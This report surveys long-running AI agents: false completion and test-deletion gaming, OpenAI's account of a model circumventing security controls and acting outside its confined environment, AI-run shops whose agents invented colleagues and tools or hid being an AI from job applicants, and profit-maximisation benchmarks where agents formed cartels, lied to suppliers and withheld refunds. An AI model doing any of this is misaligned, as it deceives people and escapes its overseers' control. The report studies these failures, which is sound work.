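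Both companies also promote uses with no end point. In Claude Code, a routine runs on a schedule until someone turns it off. Anthropic's example checks a feedback channel every hour and keeps working until it has dealt with every bug report it found in that run. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes permanent threads that accumulate context, including a "Chief of Staff" thread for messages, meetings and unfinished business.

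The hourly routine resembles the thermostat from the first section. It never finishes, but each run has a point at which enough work has been done, and if no bug reports arrive overnight, the agent has nothing to do. A Ralph loop would restart the agent even with no work left, and the agent might then add a new cryptography feature. An operator who wants an agent to run indefinitely can therefore still specify how much work is enough, as long as the work arrives in countable units.

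### Memory and false completion

To keep working on one goal, an agent has to remember what it is supposed to do. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job produces far more than fits. Codex handles this by *compaction*. It summarises the relevant parts of the thread and discards details that seem less important, which may include a restriction that the user mentioned once, six hours earlier.

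Codex reduces this risk by storing the goal separately and repeating it in continuation prompts, so instructions in the goal should last longer than a restriction the user adds later in an ordinary message. Users can also edit the goal itself. However, Vaughan cites a bug report that compaction in the middle of a turn can drop the continuation prompt, after which the agent may lose track of its objective. The original Ralph loop largely avoids this problem because every pass begins by reading the full instructions from a file, but anything that earlier passes did not write down is lost.

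An agent that remembers its goal can still wrongly conclude that it has reached it. In Codex, the model that did the work also decides whether the work is complete. Claude Code uses a separate model as the judge, but that model cannot run commands or open files, so it relies on what appears in the conversation. If Claude runs only half the tests but reports that the whole suite passes, the judge may be unable to detect the error. A user can instead attach a script that runs the tests at the end of each turn, but this works only for conditions that a script can check.

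Each additional check adds to the risk that a job ends before the work is finished, because the loop stops the first time the judge returns "met". Suppose a judge wrongly accepts unfinished work 1% of the time and its errors are independent. If the job needs five checks, the chance of a false finish is about 5%. If it needs 40, the chance is about 33%. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that has rejected a piece of bad work will tend to reject it again, but longer jobs still give the judge more chances to err.

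A judge can also be right that an agent met its condition when the result isn't what the user wanted. An agent can satisfy the condition "all tests pass" by deleting a failing test, so Anthropic advises users to add constraints, such as leaving other test files unchanged. In another of Dex's experiments, one loop wrote the specifications for a productivity app from half a page of notes, and a second loop built the app from them. Dex didn't read the specifications or the code during the process. The app was poor, and when he went back, he found that the specifications were far from what he wanted. A better judge for the second loop would not have helped, because it would have checked the app against those same specifications.

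People can catch such mistakes by inspecting the work, but they are tempted to read the agent's own report instead, which Osmani calls "summary substitution". Vaughan (2026) argues in *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* that the work becomes harder to verify the longer an agent runs unsupervised. That seems right, since the reviewer has more to check and watched none of it happen. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guide reports how often agents wrongly declare a goal complete, so it is hard to judge how well the required audits work.

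### Work outside the authorised scope

The most serious failures on record happened while the agent was still working, and had little to do with when it stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the environment OpenAI had confined it to.

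In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results publicly, and got past restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. The leak seems to have done no harm and may even have helped the field, but OpenAI could not undo it.

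In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem for which other systems had already submitted successful solutions. Those solutions were private, but the model tried to obtain them. When a security control blocked its first attempt, it worked around the control and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that a series of actions can add up to something nobody would approve, even if each action looks acceptable alone.

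A clear completion condition would probably have prevented neither incident. In the first, the agent overstepped because it had two conflicting instructions and persistently followed the wrong one. The benchmark always rewards fewer steps, but that doesn't explain the agent's behavior, since publishing the result did nothing to lower the number of steps. In the second, the task had an obvious finish, a solved problem, and the agent went out of bounds to reach it. A completion condition tells an agent when to stop. Limits on what it may do before then have to come from the boundaries in the brief, which work only if the agent respects them or the software enforces them.

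OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and made it easier for users to inspect long sessions. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within bounds for longer. This suggests that forgetting explains at least some of the scope failures, though it cannot explain an agent that describes its own workaround to the user. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for a person to review.

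To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried, without good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model does not always repeat its original behaviour in a replay.

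OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative and was still tuning them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

Ordinary operators may have much less protection than OpenAI's staff had in July. Setting a goal in Claude Code does not change what Claude may do without asking, so if Claude needs approval overnight, work on the goal stops until the user responds. Anthropic tells users who want Claude to run unattended to turn on auto mode, which approves Claude's actions without them.

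## What happened when agents were given real shops?

The best-documented attempts to have an agent run a whole business come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup of about ten people. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, began with a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. They then moved to real businesses, starting with a fridge in an office in 2025 and adding a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm in 2026. Each agent's brief was to make a profit. Most of the businesses lost money, and people did more of the work than the headlines suggested.

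### Project Vend, phase one

In spring 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The brief told Claudius that it owned a vending machine and should "generate profits" by stocking popular products. Claudius had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero.

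Claudius chose the shop's stock and prices. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also had an email tool for ordering goods from wholesalers and requesting physical work from Andon Labs, which charged an hourly fee. The tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius.

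Apart from the threat of bankruptcy, this is much like the shop brief in the first section, which any profit at all would satisfy.

The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost value, most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of tungsten cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had jokingly asked for one of these heavy metal blocks, others then wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also handed out discount codes to people who asked, gave some items away, and charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

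Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that costs the shop $3 needs a list price of $4 to break even. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius passed up an $85 profit because it was bad at noticing opportunities, not because it had reached a level of profit that counted as enough.

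The strangest failure began on 31 March, when Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting at which security had supposedly explained the episode as a joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this, though it notes that some of the set-up was deceptive.

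### Seven machines and a safety report

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers six language models, more than 500 customers and just over $14,000 in total sales, or about $2,000 a machine. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

The largest potential loss came from a "Happy Hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including special orders. One customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck. Another bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's count, it had taken $40 for goods that would cost $493,345 to supply. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled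 the orders.

People caught other mistakes before they did any damage. A reviewer blocked an email in which the vending business asked MIT to license its algorithms. Pranksters created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody got a laptop, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

Some agents also made things up to satisfy whoever was asking. One, running on GPT-5, said it had an internal script that filled an Amazon shopping cart. It had no such tool, but it kept saying so under repeated questioning. Another, running on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, invented a four-person pricing team, with names, and the results of a safety inspection that never happened.

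Andon Labs also looked for power-seeking, which had worried Omohundro and Bostrom. The agents often tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as any business would. None tried to collect sensitive information about customers, refused maintenance or resisted shutdown. This is mildly reassuring, but agents that could barely run a small shop had little chance of accumulating power, and Andon Labs had built and operated the agents itself.

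### Project Vend, phase two

Project Vend continued after its first month under the name "Vendings and Stuff". Andon Labs' examples use the same name, so its report and Anthropic's partly describe the same shop. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the business began to make money. Loss-making weeks became rare, and Claudius expanded to New York and London, with a second machine in San Francisco.

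By then, Anthropic and Andon Labs had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They had also given Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could now create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered. A new prompt made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, instead of naming a low price and an optimistic date as it had before. A separate agent took over custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a person.

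The developers also gave Claudius a manager, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set it targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. One of Cash's messages reports revenue of $408.75 for the day, 208% of the target, and a target of $15,000 for the quarter, of which the business had so far earned $2,649.20. (Cash then gave a remaining gap that was about $64 too small.)

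After Cash became CEO, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up revenue entirely. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money despite its CEO. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

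Anthropic considers forcing Claudius to follow procedures one of the most effective changes. That's plausible, since checking the cost before quoting a price prevents sales below cost. But the models, tools, prompts and locations changed over the same months, and Anthropic's employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for deals, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Anthropic could have learned more about whether managers help by, for example, giving a CEO to the New York machine but not the London one.

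Claudius remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote to name the CEO agent, an employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius eventually announced that a human employee, Mihir, was the new CEO, and the people running the project had to step in.

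Anthropic then gave Wall Street Journal reporters control of Claudius in their newsroom, where they tested the set-ups from both phases. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the agent's job was to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but that the reporters quickly manipulated it. Anthropic mentions the "creative ways" the reporters found to get things free. Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* calls the machine "socialist" and treats the trial as a failure.

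Customers assigned to break a shop are a poor guide to how it would do with ordinary customers. They could still have provided the project's fairest comparison of the two set-ups, with both facing the same hostile customers, but Anthropic's report doesn't give separate results for each.

### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs rented a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, for three years at $7,500 a month. It put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's mission was to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Andon Labs wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could do "whatever it wanted" with the space. The lease will cost $270,000 in total, nearly three times Luna's budget.

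Luna chose a "slow life" theme and stocked candles, board games, art prints and books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It found painters on the review site Yelp, directed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for credit, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Luna already had $100,000, so seeking credit was an attempt to acquire more resources, but people opening a shop also apply for loans.

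The shop needed human staff, so Luna posted job advertisements. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that about a hundred people applied and that Luna interviewed 20 of them in video calls of 5 to 15 minutes, doing most of the talking. When one applicant remarked that its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. Many others finished the interview still believing they had spoken to a person.

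According to Vedomosti, Luna didn't volunteer that it was an AI but didn't hide it either. But daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, says Luna chose not to tell candidates when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring them. If that is right, Luna treated openness with applicants as something it could trade off against its goal. An agent asked only to make a profit has to work out for itself which ways of doing so are unacceptable.

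The shop opened in April, and reporters soon listed its mistakes. Luna ordered far too many candles and left the shop understaffed on a busy weekend. Barmann (2026), in *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles*, reports unequal pay, though a staff of about three is too small to show whether Luna was biased. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), reports that Luna also made false statements about the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote that entry's summary, so it is weaker evidence than a reporter's visit.

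Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day, which leaves about $250 for wages, stock and everything else. That seems optimistic unless Luna meant $500 after paying for the goods. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The founders were right, as the shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report in April and $62,000 about four months after opening. The later figure comes from Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a report in the New York Times. Between the two reports, the shop lost roughly $12,000 a month. If the figures include rent, it accounts for more than half of that monthly loss.

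### The August dismissal

Luna was a lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, including late ones that left nobody to open the shop. When an employee who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it through Venmo, where it had no account. But it also posted one person's salary in a public Slack channel and messaged staff late at night. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, told the Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

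In August, news spread that Luna had fired a worker, apparently the first time an AI had dismissed a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes what happened, based on Andon Labs' logs. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

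Accounts differ on what Luna did before the dismissal. The logs reportedly contain repeated warnings and extra training, while Entrepreneur says that Luna's only response to 27 late arrivals across the staff was some version of "no worries". The warnings may have been so mild that both accounts describe the same messages. Either way, Luna would probably not have dismissed anyone that month if Andon Labs had not raised the question. In an interview relayed by The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Petersson said that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt, and that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

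### The Stockholm café

Andon Café opened in Stockholm on 18 April 2026 (Business Today, 2026), run by an agent named Mona on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Mona had a starting budget of $21,000 and was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself.

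Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Its main obstacle was BankID, the digital ID that Swedish firms and authorities use to check who is signing, because only a person can have one. Vedomosti reports that Mona took a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall without looking for the cheapest supplier, because Vattenfall did not ask for BankID.

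Day-to-day ordering went worse. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the baristas explained the problem, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. On other days Mona missed the bakery's deadline, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, because Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of it.

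By early May the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Landymore's headline described Mona as driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A few weeks of trading can support either headline, since any new café spends heavily before it has regular customers. Andon Labs itself hoped that the early losses were mostly set-up costs.

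Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reported in August that Mona, while running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had spent about $38,000 in its first months and brought in $9,000. If those figures are right, the loss exceeded the original budget by about $8,000, and Andon Labs presumably put in more money. Mona seems to have kept operating after its balance fell below zero, which Claudius's instructions had defined as bankruptcy.

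Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which gave more weight to the café's finances and began to cut orders. The café already had 6,000 napkins, so it would have needed fewer deliveries under either model, though GPT-5.5 may well be a better manager.

### What the agents decided and what people did

Petersson describes the shops as having no human "decision-makers", as Fortune (2026) reports, though they do have human workers. The division of labour was less tidy than that:

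| Work | The agent's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and prices | Chose the products and set the prices | Made the final purchases for the office machines |
| Premises | Luna designed the shop and hired painters | Andon Labs signed the leases |
| Permits | Mona applied for outdoor seating | Andon Labs helped Luna with permits |
| Hiring | Luna advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay |
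| Physical work | Gave instructions on Slack | Staff made coffee, stocked shelves and served customers |
| Dismissal | Luna wrote the policy and recommended dismissal | Andon Labs prompted the review, checked the result and carried it out |

The agents did make many ordinary decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, answers sceptics on the technology forum Hacker News who had asked for logs separating the agent's decisions from people's. It says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" about broken tools and strategic questions. This is probably roughly true, but the logs would be much better evidence, because the agent whose autonomy is in dispute wrote the post and Andon Labs' other agents had made up tools and colleagues.

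Luna also depended on people to notice what it had missed and remind it of its own rules. This help went beyond the ordinary shop work, such as greeting customers and restocking shelves, that visiting reporters described in articles such as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). A Stockholm barista quoted by Ynet said that Mona would have found it very hard to cope without someone physically there to fix things. The published results therefore probably overstate the agents' abilities, since they measure an agent together with the people correcting it.

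### Why Andon Labs does this, and the case against

Andon Labs says that it runs real businesses to expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm. Backlund told ABC News, in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026), that the goal is to see how models behave in situations that will become common. The company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, says, "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Presumably, firms will stop checking agents' work once the agents are good enough, so safety has to come from somewhere else. In its safety report, however, Andon Labs planned to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until its agents could withstand tricks like the $5 MacBooks.

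Some critics see the shops mainly as publicity. Barmann's *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except as a marketing tool for Andon Labs, and concedes that his own coverage helps with the marketing. The company does gain from the attention, but that alone doesn't make its findings false, and many of them are embarrassing. The attention also affects the shop's business, because some customers come to see the AI and would never have visited an ordinary candle shop.

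The design is weak for other reasons too. It has no control, such as a nearby shop with the same rent and budget but a human manager, although the founders told reporters that they wanted a controlled experiment. Plenty of new shops lose money for their first four months, so the loss at Andon Market doesn't show how much Luna was at fault. The experiments also include only one shop of each kind, and the café changed models partway through. They work well for finding failures nobody had thought to test for, but are much less useful for estimating how often such failures would occur or comparing an agent with a person.

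A more serious complaint is that these experiments affect people who never agreed to take part. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police had to send back. When Mona made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison considers it unethical to take up people's time like this, and wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects others. He compares the cafe with AI Village, an earlier experiment whose agents angered the programmer Rob Pike with unsolicited emails of thanks.

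Andon Labs had something close to that safeguard in 2025, when Claudius's first email tool could not reach the outside world and a reviewer stopped the email to MIT. The company has also protected its employees by paying them regardless of what Luna decides. Suppliers, officials and job applicants, who became involved only when the shops moved out of the office, have no such protection. If a person read each outgoing email, the agents would cause them less trouble, but Andon Labs would learn less about what the agents do when nobody is checking.

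### How much profit was enough?

In these briefs, the agents were asked for profits, a profit or a profitable café, but never for as much profit as possible. The agents turned these loose goals into finite targets, such as Cash's 100 items a week and $15,000 a quarter, or Luna's $500 a day. An agent can in principle reach any of these targets and stop.

The agents so rarely reached their targets that it is hard to tell whether they would have stopped there. The best clue is a message from the day revenue reached 208% of the daily target of about $197, in which Cash urged Claudius to "build the empire". But the business had earned less than a fifth of its quarterly target, so even an agent with limited ambition had reason to keep going. A better test would be to tell a competent shop agent that $500 a week is enough, then observe what it does in a week when it makes $500 by Wednesday.

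Claudius and Luna, the agents running the shops, mostly failed by giving too little weight to profit and too much to pleasing whoever was talking to them, which is the opposite of the failure that worries safety researchers. Their operators pushed them to pursue profit harder, using a CEO agent, reminders about profitability and, in Stockholm, a new model that put more weight on money. The businesses were losing money or had only just stopped losing it at the time, so the operators have not yet had to decide what to do with an agent that makes a comfortable profit and doesn't try to make more.

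## What do agents do when told to maximise profit?

The agents in Andon Labs' real shops had loose instructions and usually erred by being too generous. In the company's simulated businesses, agents are told to make as much money as possible, and several models have responded by fixing prices with rivals, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. But the model with the highest score in September 2026 had no recorded lies, so the instruction alone cannot explain the misconduct.

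### The 2025 simulation and its breakdowns

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent looked up products, emailed wholesalers, set prices and told a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about the firms. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

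An equation determined how much customers bought. GPT-4o assigned each product a reference price, a level of base sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. In an invented example, a drink costs the agent $1 a can, sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of −2. If the agent raises the price by 10%, to $2.20, it sells eight cans and its daily profit falls from $10 to $9.60. The program also adjusted sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise. The agent saw none of these values and had to infer them from its sales.

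The score was the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus unsold stock at cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs. A person with no prior knowledge of the task reached $844 in a single five-hour run. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476, below the starting balance, and every model failed in some runs.

The breakdowns usually began on the delivery date given in a supplier's email. The agent tried to stock the goods that morning, but they would not arrive until later in the day. When the attempt failed, the agent treated a delay of a few hours as a crisis. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the charge to the FBI as theft. The harness kept prompting it to continue its mission, and it kept refusing. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 with one second's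 notice.

A full memory does not seem to explain these failures. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and across the models the date memory filled was barely correlated with the date sales stopped (0.17).

Backlund and Petersson also removed the daily fee in some runs with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, but sales did not rise. Without the fee, the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. It was doing the same thing over and over, which suggests a fault rather than a decision that $500 was enough.

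### A brief with an end point and no sufficient level

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 starting balance and $2 daily fee but runs for a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. The task is also harder because suppliers may quote absurd prices, switch the goods, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time.

Under the prompt, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profits and its bank balance over the year, and only the final balance will count. Commentators on the spring 2026 results quoted a blunter line from it: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". In the terms of the first section, this brief leaves the means open and has a clear end point, the last day of the year, but it sets no balance that counts as enough. An agent that decided $5,000 was enough and stopped there would get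 the same score as one that tried for more but also ended with $5,000, so the results cannot show whether a model has limited ambition.

Andon Labs estimated what a good player could earn when it launched the benchmark in late 2025. It took the most profitable product that any model had found, assumed that the player could halve the supplier's price, and set aside about two months for working out from sales data how best to stock the machine. That came to $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or roughly $63,000. This is a rough estimate, not a maximum or a result that any player achieved.

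Scores have climbed quickly but remain far below that estimate. Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude Opus 4.6 beat both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in February 2026 with $8,018. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, and GPT-6 Astra led the table in September with $15,515, about a quarter of the estimate. These are averages of five solo runs, and small gaps between them mean little. For example, Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's score.

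The balances also exclude the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts model fees for a simulated year at $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

In a separate version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each receives its own score. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more when playing alone, presumably because they did not have to compete for customers.

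### A second simulation, with a rule to beat

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page also lists scores, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it is not an independent check. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to one. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese AI company StepFun, built their own simulator from a commercial vending firm's sales records. One agent starts with 40,000 yuan and manages 20 machines in factories, offices, campuses and other sites for 180 days, with instructions to maximise net assets.

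The researchers also wrote a conventional program for the same job. Each week it refills the machines to a target calculated from the last 30 days of demand, and it adjusts prices through small trials. The program finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 on average, but the other four models finished below the program, with between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs by language models made money, so these agents were not incompetent in the way the 2025 models were.

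The agents made ordinary stocking mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little stock, partly because it left machines completely empty on a quarter of site-days. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had recorded no recent sales of it. The agents also did not clearly learn from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the period than early in it, though demand conditions had changed. Each model had only three runs, all in the same simulated world.

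Shi and colleagues did not look for misconduct, and their simulation leaves little room for it. The agent buys from a catalogue at listed costs, cannot write to suppliers or customers, and faces no rivals, so it has no one to deceive. They also review other shop simulations, including RetailBench (a supermarket), MerchantBench (an online store) and E-Commerce Bench (up to four online stores). These also score agents mainly by the wealth they accumulate, so it is normal in this kind of research to set no level of profit that counts as enough.

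### Cartels, false quotes and unpaid refunds

Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model for which Andon Labs reported serious misconduct. In the Arena, it persuaded competitors to raise prices together, which took a bottle of water to $3, and congratulated itself. Futurism also reports that it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied this months later. Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it did not pay. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used similar deceptive practices.

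Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises other outlets' coverage, adds that Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being told to and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

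That last scheme resembles the acquisition of power that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted more closely than anything that happened in the real shops, because the agent sought control over a competitor as a way to make money. But the plan was limited to a snack business, and a human wholesaler might well try the same.

Agents also lie to suppliers in solo runs, where they have no rivals. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one solo run that meets this standard, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

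GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to conceal duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. None of the three September models colluded on prices, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times.

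In the table below, the balances come from solo runs, while any cartels took place in the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Formed cartels, invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels, deceived others |
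| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices, rejected cartels |

Honest models finished both first and last. Astra's first place shows that an agent can do well without cheating. GPT-5.5 earned about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7, which on its own could suggest that honesty lowers profit. These comparisons can't show how much a particular lie earned, because the models also differ in skill. Measuring that would require running the same model twice, once with the lies blocked.

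### Better behaviour and a lower score

Andon Labs found no instance in Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than those models, and its balance was well below theirs. At first glance, this suggests that good conduct costs money.

Opus 4.8 did poorly mostly because of bad business decisions, not scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document around a hundred times per run. It could have avoided all of these mistakes without being dishonest.

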